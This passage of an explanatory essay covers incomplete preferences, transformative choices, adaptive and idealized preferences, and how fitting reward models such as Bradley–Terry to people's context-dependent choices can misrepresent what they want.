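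For the violinist, the set might contain two functions. One gives more weight to income and assigns A, A+ and B the values 5, 6 and 2. The other gives more weight to music and assigns them 2, 3 and 7. Both rank A+ above A, so she prefers A+ to A, but only the first ranks either of them above B. If each extra $1,000 in salary adds 1 to the law job's value on both functions, both rank law higher when it pays more than $85,000 and the orchestra higher when law pays less than $77,000. When law pays between those amounts, she has no preference between the two jobs.

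We can describe the gambler in the same way, with one utility function for each weight on losses from 1 to 1.5. If she has an even chance of winning $20 or losing some other sum, accepting the gamble is better under every function when the possible loss is below about $13.33, and refusing is better under every function when it is above $20. Between those amounts, the better option depends on the function, and her answer depends on what she has recently seen. On this view, her stable preferences are the ones that hold in every context, and her other choices show only how heavily she was weighting losses at the time.

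The approach has odd results when chance is involved. Suppose the income function gives careers in law, music and teaching the numbers 10, 0 and 4, and the music function gives them 0, 10 and 4. A coin toss between law and music has an expected utility of 5 on both functions, so the violinist should prefer it to teaching. Yet she prefers neither law nor music to teaching. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes that a person should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. This principle rules out preferring the coin toss. It holds for complete preferences, but Lederman shows that it conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. In *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023), he asks whether a related puzzle shows that rationality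 requires completeness.

In another case, the set of functions gives a more natural answer. A coin flip determines which of two sealed envelopes contains the law contract and which the orchestra contract, and someone then adds $10 to the left one. However the coin landed, the violinist has no preference between the envelopes' actual contents. But the left envelope gives her the same chance of each contract as the right, plus $10, so every function in her set ranks it higher. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that she should prefer it. A person with incomplete preferences can still choose sensibly under risk, but she has to give up some principle that looks obvious.

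### Options on a par

The violinist's two jobs fail the usual test for equality, since an extra $1,000 doesn't settle the choice. Many philosophers conclude that she can't compare them. Ruth Chang thinks the jobs could instead be "on a par", meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal.

Chang points out that we can compare Mozart with a very bad sculptor, since Mozart was clearly more creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, ending with Michelangelo. If one sculptor can be compared with Mozart, it seems unlikely that a small improvement would make the next one impossible to compare with him. So we can compare Mozart with Michelangelo, even though neither seems more creative and a slightly more creative Michelangelo still wouldn't clearly surpass Mozart.

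Critics reply that small steps prove little when a term is vague. Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but removing enough does. Perhaps it is vague which of the two artists was more creative. The disagreement matters less for choice than it may seem, because on either view the violinist may take either job. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) find that the test with small improvements need not reveal any problem for rational choice. Parity adds an account of why such a choice feels different from tossing a coin between two identical tins of soup. The jobs differ in ways that matter to the violinist, and on Chang's view she can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to prefer it.

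### Mistakes by a person's own lights

We can judge a person's choices without assuming any axioms by showing her everything she chose and what she gave up for it. If she would have chosen differently while caring about the same things, she made a mistake. The academic who paid $60 for her own contract made a mistake, as did the violinist who went from $81,000 to the orchestra and then to $80,000, and the people in transfer tests who wanted points but took the symbol worth fewer. The guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake did not make a mistake, and neither did the violinist who gave up A+ and stayed in the orchestra.

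The gambler wasted $1.50 each time she bought the ticket and paid to get rid of it, and she could see that under either set of weights. But the money pump doesn't show whether a lost dollar should count the same as a dollar won or one and a half times as much. She could stop the loss by settling on one weight and trading consistently, which would give her a single utility function for these gambles. She could also stop it by leaving her preferences incomplete and following a policy of neither buying nor paying to return a ticket when her two sets of weights disagree about it.

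## When values change, which ones should count?

The gambler can stop losing money by settling on one weight for losses, and it hardly matters which. Other people have to make a choice that will change what they value. In *Big Decisions*, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had turned into a "boring type" once they had them. He eventually had a child, became as boring as his friends, and was happy. He seemed to approve of being the kind of person he had not wanted to become.

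It is hard to say whether he chose well, because that depends on which of his values we judge by. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that weighing costs and benefits could settle such cases. The person would have to base the calculation on his current mindset, which the choice will change (Oxford University Press blog, 2021).

### Present values or later ones

The simplest answer is that a person should go by the values they have when they choose. They can still take their future happiness into account, but only as far as they care about it now. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes cases that test this view. Erik loves white-knuckle rides, and his pension scheme offers him a free trip to a theme park at the age of ninety if he pays in an extra £50 this month. If only his present love of thrills counts, he should pay, though he probably won't enjoy the trip. A defender of the view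 could reply that Erik now values only rides he will enjoy. That reply doesn't help with Fernando, who wants a tenth of his pension to go to charity but knows that, once he retires, he will want his children to have it. He can make the gift binding today. If only his present values count, he may do so, overriding what he will want when he is living on the pension.

Going by later values probably doesn't settle whether to have the child. The father was happy with his choice, but if he had stayed childless, he would probably have kept his old values and been happy with that choice too. Later values can also count against both options. In Pettigrew's example, Cheragh has a novel in mind that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards and make her wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had.

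Approval after the event is also easy to produce. Pettigrew discusses a worry that L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about "nudges", which steer people towards an option without forbidding the others. If a nudge is legitimate when the person approves of it afterwards, then a nudge that changes her values may pass the test only because it changed them.

### Weighing them all together

Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as something like a company. The present self is the current chief executive and should choose on behalf of them all. Pettigrew evaluates each option by averaging the values that the selves would place on the resulting life, weighted by how much each self counts.

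Suppose the man now values staying childless at 6 and becoming a father at 2, but would value fatherhood at 9 once he was a father. If he stays childless, his values won't change, so that option scores 6 under any weighting. If his present and later selves get equal weight, fatherhood scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5, and he should stay childless. If his later self gets 60% of the weight, fatherhood scores 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.2, and he should have the child. The answer changes when the later self's weight passes about 57%.

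Pettigrew thinks the weights should depend partly on how closely the selves are connected, for instance through shared memories and values. The more fatherhood would change the man, the less his happiness as a father would count in the decision.

Past selves can have some weight too. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, and studied hard at school so that she could support herself while she played. Then she lost interest in music and took up physics, and her schoolwork won her a university place. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose grandmother set aside her own interests to educate Roshni and hoped she would go to university. He thinks each woman may give some weight to the wishes of someone whose sacrifices helped her. An obvious difference is that the grandmother never gave up her hopes, whereas Blandine changed her mind. Pettigrew answers that Blandine's earlier self never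 changed its mind either, but went out of existence with its values intact. This answer will persuade only people who already find the comparison with a company convincing.

The averaging rule counts how much the later self will value what it gets, not whether it will prefer that to what it missed. Pettigrew explains why with an example about two pills. Pill A makes a diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Pill B makes him hate lemon sorbet and hate chocolate ice cream slightly less. He can have Pill A followed by the sorbet, or Pill B followed by the ice cream. He will prefer chocolate ice cream either way, but it seems obvious that he should take Pill A and eat a dessert he loves. "I'll be glad I did it" is therefore a poor argument for having a child. The rule instead compares how good the father would find his life with how good the childless man would find his.

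That comparison needs a common scale, but the zero and unit of a utility function are arbitrary. If we measured the father's values in units half the size, his 9 would become 18. With equal weights, fatherhood would then win by 10 to 6, although nothing about him had changed. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales of different selves, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, it is an open question whether any such method succeeds. The encyclopedia also reports Paul's objection that the rule treats a person's future selves like other people. Pettigrew admits that the rule can give different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes, and thinks one level of description must be privileged.

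### What the man can't know beforehand

Paul (2015) has a more basic objection to this kind of calculation, which is that the man can't know the 9 when he needs it. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* compares a prospective parent with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned all the science of colour, but has never seen red. She can't know what seeing red is like until she leaves the room, so she can't know beforehand how much she will value it.

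Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also changes who she is, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child usually does both. She concludes that people don't choose rationally if they decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for them. This applies equally to people who decide against it, because they too have to assign a value to the life they are turning down. Paul doesn't object to deciding on other grounds.

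Paul's critics Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that new experiences often resemble familiar ones closely enough for us to estimate how desirable they would be. In another of their examples, described in the encyclopedia, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience that they can't describe, so it is reasonable to look. Paul responds that someone who relies on other people's reports isn't basing the choice on what the experience will be like, and that a choice this personal should rest on values he has assigned himself.

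Other people's reports of an experience can also mislead. In an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss, half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who isn't sure whether she will have an epidural doesn't know that her own chance of finding birth miraculous is 50%.

The man in Ullmann-Margalit's story seems to have been in a better position than Mary. He watched his friends and correctly predicted how he would change, and he could have asked them how they liked it. Their answers might have given him a rough figure for how happy he would be as a father, even if he couldn't imagine that happiness from the inside. But he couldn't have learned from them how much that happiness should count against his present dislike of what he would become. Chang goes further in *Transformative Choices*, arguing that choices like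 his, in which a later event transforms the person, pose no special difficulty for standard theories of rational choice.

### Wanting little because little was available

If later happiness counts, so does happiness that comes from lowered expectations. A pill that made a prisoner love his cell would raise the score of staying there. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster studied a common version of this, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. The book's title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them.

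Amartya Sen argued that this makes contentment a poor guide to how well people are doing. People who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems realistic. Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after the Bengal famine. Although widows were a notably deprived group, fewer than 3% of them described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half the widowers. Martha Nussbaum wrote about Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. Men who did the same work earned more and, unlike women, could move up to better jobs. Jayamma did not protest, because she accepted this as the way things were.

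Range normalisation has a similar effect. Suppose one person's available lives range in quality from 0 to 10, and another's from 0 to 100. If each rates her life by its position in her own range, the best available life scores 1 for both. A government relying on these scores couldn't distinguish the first person's life at 10 from the second's at 100, just as purely relative signals from an eye can't show which of two scenes is brighter.

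The analogy fails in other respects. If the first woman learns of a life worth 50, her old range gives it a score of (50 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 5, so it should look five times as good as the best she has. The fox does the opposite and talks himself out of wanting what he can't reach. Also, neurons adapt to high rewards as well as low ones, but we don't usually call it an injustice when a rich man gets used to good wine. To say that Jayamma's preferences are the troubling kind, we need a view about what she ought to have been able to get. Nussbaum offers such a view in her list of capabilities that every person should have, such as being able to live in good health and to work on equal terms with others. Jayamma may also have wanted better pay but thought that asking for it was useless.

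Elster suggested a partial check. If someone wants a thing and is free to have it or do without it, a lack of alternatives can't explain why she wants it. The father passes when he chooses to have a child, but not afterwards, since he can't go back to his old life. Some of his happiness may be sour grapes about the parties he now misses. But dismissing every preference that follows a loss of options would be a mistake. Someone who rates her life highly after becoming disabled may have lowered her standards, or she may have learned that disability is less bad than she had imagined.

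### What a better-informed self would want

Perhaps we can criticise adaptive preferences without an outsider's list by asking what the person herself would want if she knew more and had thought more carefully. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton gave the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's view this makes clear fluids good for him. The informed Lonnie acts as an adviser, so he needn't want any fluids for himself.

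Yudkowsky made a related proposal in 2004 that a very powerful AI should aim at people's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

These proposals are attractive partly because people already reason this way. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives two examples. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know it is a robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about its happiness. Denny is about to buy a grand piano instead of giving $10,000 to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. He knows the money would probably save several lives, and if he pictured this vividly, he would donate it.

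Carlsmith points out that Denny's case is more complicated than Alfred's. Alfred is wrong about a fact, while Denny knows the facts and we have decided that he judges better when he feels their force. Similarly, we could let the reluctant father spend a month with a friend's baby before asking what he wants. He might then want a child because he understood fatherhood better, or because the month had begun to change him.

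### Does the order of experiences matter?

A fully informed self has to get its information in some order, and the order may affect what it ends up wanting. Carlsmith imagines someone who meets Suzy, an admirer of the Stoics, and so moves away with her, reads Seneca and makes new friends. If he had met someone else first, the same books might not have appealed to him. In another of his examples, a novel with no falsehoods or errors of logic turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too has to decide whether her ideal self would have read it, and she would say yes if she had already read it herself.

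David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised related objections in the 1990s. Sobel argued that no single adviser could know from experience what every possible life is like. For example, someone who has already lived many kinds of life can't learn what it is like to grow up in an Amish community knowing few other ways to live. A defender could suggest that the adviser forget each life before starting the next and remember them all at the end, but Sobel doubted that anyone could judge well after such an ordeal. Rosati added that the adviser must have some personality, which will affect how it responds to what it learns.

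The order of experiences may not matter in the long run if the influence of old ones fades. It faded for the person with the moving reference point, m, because each new reward halved the gap left by different histories. If the same is true of the reluctant father, two versions of him who learn the same things in different orders will end up close together. But the altruist who reads the novel first may lose interest in the arguments for altruism, and then the gap will grow. Evidence that past experience shifts preferences makes it risky to assume that they converge.

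Defenders can also accept that a person has several ideal selves and rely on what those selves agree about. Carlsmith notes that none of his plausible ideal selves would devote everything to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake even if they disagree about much else. Their agreement gives a partial ranking, as the set of utility functions did for the violinist. The reluctant father's ideal selves might agree that he shouldn't have a child just to please his parents, but still disagree about whether he should have one.

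It remains unclear which ideal selves to include. If the man's actual attitudes settle this, any mistakes in those attitudes will carry over. If his ideal attitudes settle it, we first need to know which ideal self to ask. Carlsmith compares this to using the best voting procedure to vote on which voting procedure is best. One reader of the essay suggests idealising in small steps, with each version of the person approving the next, but concedes that even simple steps involve value judgements. Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves can advise the man but can't bind him, and that at some point he has to make up his own mind about what to value. That seems right, though accepting it means giving up the hope that idealisation would reveal an answer he already had.

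### Counting only what context never reverses

Economists who advise governments have to do so before people have settled on what they want. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a rule that needs no theory of anyone's true or ideal values. Under this rule, option x counts as better for a person than option y only if she never chooses y when x is available.

To apply it, the economist has to separate the options from what Bernheim and Rangel call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation that may affect the choice but that a planner shouldn't treat as part of the outcome, such as the order of a list or a number mentioned beforehand. (Hunger isn't one, because it affects what the person gets out of a meal.) They suggest asking whether the feature would stay the same if a planner chose on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red if the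 planner picked it, but it would no longer be "the car she picked on Monday." If every such detail were part of the outcome, each outcome would be available in only one situation, and the planner couldn't use her choices there as a guide to any other.

The academic with three contracts shows how the rule handles a cycle. She picks the full professorship over the associate post, the associate over the assistant, and the assistant over the full. Suppose she takes the full professorship when all three are on offer. She then never takes the associate post when she could have the full one, so the full professorship ranks higher. For the same reason, the associate post ranks above the assistant one. The rule leaves the full and assistant posts unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a cycle, as long as the data cover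 choices from every finite set of options. They also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs will sometimes overrule a choice the person would make.

But under this rule, a single contrary choice removes a ranking. Suppose someone would listen to the unpleasant noise from Ariely and colleagues' experiment for 40 cents after hearing one number, but would want at least 60 cents after hearing another. The rule then can't rank the noise plus 50 cents against silence for her. If each context has its own utility function and every set of options can come up in every context, the rule ranks x above y only when all the functions do.

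If context has larger effects, few pairs of options may keep the same order in every context. Suppose ten options are worth 1 to 10, and context can raise or lower each value independently by up to 1. Two options then keep the same order only if their values are at least 3 apart, which leaves 17 of the 45 pairs unranked. If context can shift each value by up to 3, the values have to be at least 7 apart, and 39 pairs are unranked.

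Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to restore some rankings by leaving out choices that people made when they were confused or manipulated, but they want explicit reasons for doing so. The reluctant father shows how hard that can be. He eventually chose to have a child, but suppose he would have chosen to stay childless if he had been made to decide while still hesitating. If the time of choosing is an ancillary condition, the rule ranks neither life above the other. To rank them, an economist has to decide which of the two choices to ignore, even though the father may not have been confused or manipulated in either case.

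Adaptive preferences cause the opposite problem. A woman who has learned never to apply for a better job may pass one up in every context an economist observes. Because her choices never conflict, the rule would count her present job as better for her.

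## What does a machine learn if it fits one reward function to such choices?

A machine that inferred this woman's preferences from her choices alone would also conclude that she prefers her present job. Developers face the same difficulty when they fit a chatbot's reward model to people's choices between answers. If those choices depend on context, the model may predict them well and still misrepresent what people want.

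### The Bradley–Terry model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to fit a reward model, which uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each option x has a score r(x), and the chance that a person prefers x to y depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

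This is the logistic function. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance of choosing x, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. The difference is the logarithm of the odds of choosing x, or log-odds. When there are two options, the model is the same as the earlier formula for imperfect choosers, with β times utility as the score.

To fit the model, a computer adjusts the scores until they make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a chatbot, a neural network computes the score from the user's request and the answer, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared.

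Adding the same number to every score changes no predictions, so we can set any one score to zero. The scores also include β, which measures how reliably the person chooses, so a large difference between two scores can come from either a strong preference or a person who chooses reliably.

### A perfect fit to distorted choices

Take again the person who uses range normalisation and learns about options worth 14, 50 and 86 points in one context, and 14 and 32 in another. Her stored values are 0, 0.5 and 1 in the first context and 0 and 1 in the second. If her log-odds of choosing one option over another are 4 times the difference in stored value, she will choose as follows:

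| Choice | Difference in stored value | Log-odds | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or 14 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| 86 or 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| 86 or 14 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| 32 or 14 | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| 32 or 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 88% |
| 32 or 86 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

With enough choices, the fit gives r(14) = 0, r(50) = 2, r(32) = 4 and r(86) = 4. These scores reproduce every probability in the table exactly, so testing them on more choices of the same kind would reveal no problem. Yet 32 scores higher than 50, so a machine that used these scores to choose between those two options for her would pick 32 and leave her 18 points worse off each time.

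The fitted reward function mispredicts her choices if she learns about the 32-point option again, this time beside the 86-point one. The 32-point option is now the worse of the two, so its stored value falls from 1 to 0. She then chooses the 50-point option over the 32-point one 88% of the time, whereas the old scores predict 12%.

Fitting the model to all her choices doesn't solve this. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of choices from before and after the change. She chose 32 over 50 half the time, which implies r(32) is 2, the same as r(50). But she chose 32 over 86 about 26% of the time, which implies r(32) is 2.95, and she chose 32 over 14 about 74% of the time, which implies it is 1.05. No single score matches all three rates. The fitting will still produce a compromise score that makes her look indifferent between 32 and 50, although she had a clear preference both before and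 after the change.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem with attention. If people pay the same limited attention to every comparison, this only rescales the reward. If their attention varies, generally no single reward function represents their choices, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model still produces one.

We could let each option's score depend on where she learned about it, giving 32 a score of 4 if she learned about it beside 14 and 0 if beside 86. This larger function would predict her choices at both times, but it would still rank 32 above 50 in the first period.

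We can call that ranking wrong only if we assume that she wants points, which her choices alone don't show. If she also enjoys picking the best available option, as Molinaro and Collins suggest people do, the high score for 32 might partly reflect something she values. We could write out the payoffs and ask her to choose again. Most people in Anlló and colleagues' study took the higher payoff when they could see the numbers. But we would still have to make the sensible assumption that a choice made with the numbers in view is better evidence of her aims than one made from memory.

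### Why more choices don't separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this difficulty is general. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. A machine that watches her sees only the behaviour. At least four combinations would produce the choices in the table:

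| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Points | She compares range-normalised memories, with some random slips |
| Whatever the fitted scores rank highest | She usually picks what she wants more |
| The opposite of the fitted scores | She usually picks what she wants less |
| Nothing in particular | She follows fixed habits |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. They assume the machine already knows what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

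A machine could use any of the four explanations to predict her choices, but to act for her it has to pick one, and if it picks the wrong one it could serve her very badly. Its shortfall is the difference between how well it does and the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, however the machine acts, its shortfall under at least one reward function that fits her behaviour is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

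Scientists often choose the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. They find that some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Any program that describes a person's wants and mistakes can be used to work out what she does. A few more lines turn it into a program that describes her as wanting to do exactly what she does and always succeeding. This explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one, and it treats none of her choices as mistakes.

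We also can't use simplicity to determine whether she pursues her aims or defeats them, because reversing both the reward function and the planner produces the same behaviour and takes very little extra code.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation was a single character, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic steps such as reversing a sign are short. They also conjecture that the correct explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, partly because a full account of someone's biases would have to specify details such as why arbitrary numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine. The problem with reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

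Simplicity is more useful once we have ruled out the absurd explanations on other grounds. Suppose people usually pick what they want when the options are few and fully described. If our chooser takes 50 points over 32 on paper, we can then reject the explanation that she wants fewer points. A single rule about how she remembers rewards explains her other choices more simply than a separate set of wants for each context. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. They note that people often agree about who is acting irrationally, which suggests that people share some normative assumptions. They hope that a few will be enough for a machine to learn the rest from data.

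The theorem concerns only behaviour, so evidence from the brain could also help. Neural recordings might show that she rescales rewards, which would support the first explanation in the table. But we would still have to decide whether she values the points or the rescaled signal.

### What response times add

A machine can also learn from how long people take to choose. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, studied networks designed to infer a new person's reward function from a small set of her comparisons, without retraining. They proved that a simplified, one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited data. As a person's preference gets stronger, the chance that she chooses the option she prefers levels off. For example, doubling the difference in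 reward between two options from 2 to 4 raises that chance only from 88% to 98%. The network applies one fixed linear rule to everyone's choices, and no such rule can recover the differences in reward from these chances for every possible person.

People tend to decide faster when their preference is stronger. In the model that Sun and colleagues use, evidence for one option over the other builds up at an average rate equal to the difference in reward, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. If we count a choice of x as +1 and a choice of y as −1, then

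r(x) − r(y) = ½ × (average choice / average response time)

For a difference of 2, the average choice is 0.76 and the average time is 0.19 in the model's units, so the formula gives ½ × 0.76 / 0.19 = 2. For a difference of 4, the averages are 0.96 and 0.12, and the formula gives 4. The ratio rises in proportion to the strength of the preference, so a linear rule can use it.

In simulations with people unlike those in the training data, response times raised the simple network's accuracy from 78% to 89%, and that of GPT-2, an early language model, from 69% to 88%. For people similar to those in the training data, response times slightly lowered accuracy. Sun and colleagues also used food choices made by 42 real participants. Given 16 example choices from each new type of person, GPT-2 predicted further choices with 63% accuracy without response times and about 70% with them.

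Sun and colleagues prove the failure only for the simplified network, though they describe it as a fundamental limit of binary choices. Under the same assumptions, fitting the Bradley–Terry model directly to a new person's choices would recover her reward function if the comparisons were numerous and varied enough. Response times can still speed up learning, though Sun and colleagues note that measuring them reliably may be hard in practice.

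Response times also don't solve the problem of range normalisation. If our chooser quickly picks 32 over 50, her speed shows that the stored values are far apart. A machine that used her speed would become more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Context effects in the judgements that train chatbots

The order in which people see two answers seems to have little effect on their judgments on average. In the data used by *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), where positions were randomised, people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time, though some individuals could still favour the first answer and others the second. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, judging the same kind of pairs, preferred the second answer over 60% of the time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two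 answers were and later rated them again in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, though judging similarity may be easier than deciding which answer is better.

Earlier items may matter more than the order within a pair. An annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported that after several very subjective texts, the next one seemed less subjective than it otherwise would have. This resembles how neurons adapt to recent rewards, but it is one person's impression of a different task, and the dataset's creators didn't measure the effect.

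Wording can have a large effect on people's ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words. People's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, and by 16 to 30 points in another 12.5%. One person gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the other. Three pairs is a small sample, and some raters may have seen differences in meaning that the researchers did not.

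The alternatives being compared also affect how decisive people are. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. If each chatbot has one score, the results of two similar chatbots against other chatbots determine how often one should beat the other. Based on those results, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 should have won 60.3% of its decisive votes against the smaller one, but it won 64.7%.

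This happened with many related chatbots. The log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted for two versions of the same model, 1.26 times for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% chance of winning to 76%. Newer data showed the same pattern less clearly. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that people compare similar answers on the few details that differ, as a diner might choose between two nearly identical steaks by the sauce.

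The effect makes little difference to the overall ranking, because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. It also may not apply to reward models, which score one answer to one request rather than a chatbot's answers in general. In a dataset of human preferences between summaries, the log-odds were 1.17 times as large when both summaries came from the same system, but this didn't hold in the training portion alone.

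Bakshi and colleagues also looked for an effect of adding a third answer. When extended to larger sets, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that a new option leaves the relative odds of the old ones unchanged. When people rated several answers on one screen, only one pair of models showed a near-copy clearly taking more support from the answer it resembled than from the others. The evidence that the set of alternatives changes people's judgements of chatbots is therefore much weaker than the evidence from transfer tests.

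### Disagreement between people and within one person

People who compare chatbot answers often disagree. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to judge pairs of answers from a widely used training dataset, and they agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's researchers had agreed with its annotators about 63% of the time. Wu also cites a study in which disagreement in over 30% of examples came from systematic differences, not random error.

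Pooling such judgements can make a reward model's ranking of two answers depend on which other answers are compared, even if no individual's ranking does. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers B, R, G and the other 40% rank them R, G, B. If the training data compares only B and R, the model scores B higher, because B wins 60% of the time. If the data compares all three pairs equally often, R beats G every time but B beats G only 60% of the time. R then has more total wins than B, so the Bradley–Terry fit scores R higher. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a reversal of this kind in a simulation. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), pairwise choices from a mixed group can't identify the distribution of preferences in it, and researchers need rankings of at least three answers.

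People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones.

Inconsistency of this size is compatible with a fixed reward function. Someone who picks her preferred answer 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, even if her values never change. Two people with identical reward functions and the same rate of slips would also agree 68% of the time. So if 68% were typical, variation within each person could account for most of the disagreement behind the 63% figure. But the two figures come from different tasks, and 75 comparisons leave a margin of error of at least 10 points, so we can't tell from these studies what share of the disagreement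 comes from people's own inconsistency. To find out, researchers would need to have several people each judge the same pairs twice.

Some answers may come from people who have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another dataset, they found that less consistent annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

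Many people also don't notice when someone changes their answer. In Wu's experiment, participants chose an answer and then justified it. On four of the 20 comparisons, the page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. In 91% of these cases, they didn't object. This suggests that they held many of the preferences weakly or had forgotten the details, though it doesn't show that they would have chosen differently a second time.

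Developers may not notice unstable judgements either. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the labels in the training data, the reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu also reversed half the labels, which removed all information about which answers people preferred, and used the resulting model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. The model's score for its pick rose with the number of answers available, but the pick's score from a model trained on the original labels did not.

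## What can value learning aim at instead?

Suppose a woman asks her phone's assistant to show her less news at night. The assistant still shows her a little, and she opens more of it at night than during the day. If developers fitted a reward function to her clicks, the assistant would treat her as someone who loves late news and show her more, whereas fitting the function to her request would make the assistant show her less.

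*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that a utility function is a poor definition of human values, partly because it records what people choose but not why. In a test for young children called Less Is More, a child points at a tray of five treats or a tray of two, and gets the other one. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats, and so get two, even though they understand the rule. A utility function fitted to those choices would rank two treats above five. Sotala adds that wanting and liking depend on separate processes in the brain, so a person might crave the news at midnight without enjoying it.

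Researchers have proposed several other targets for value learning, and they would lead the assistant to treat her request very differently.

### Allowing for predictable mistakes

Developers could keep looking for one fixed set of values but stop treating people's mistakes as random. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences together with her false beliefs and impatience.

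To model impatience, the program divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means a more impatient person. Suppose k is 1, and Alice values a doughnut at 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 12. When she is 10 steps from the doughnut shop and 12 from the café, the doughnut is worth 10/11 = 0.91 and the meal 12/13 = 0.92, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth 12/3 = 4, so she stops for a doughnut. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

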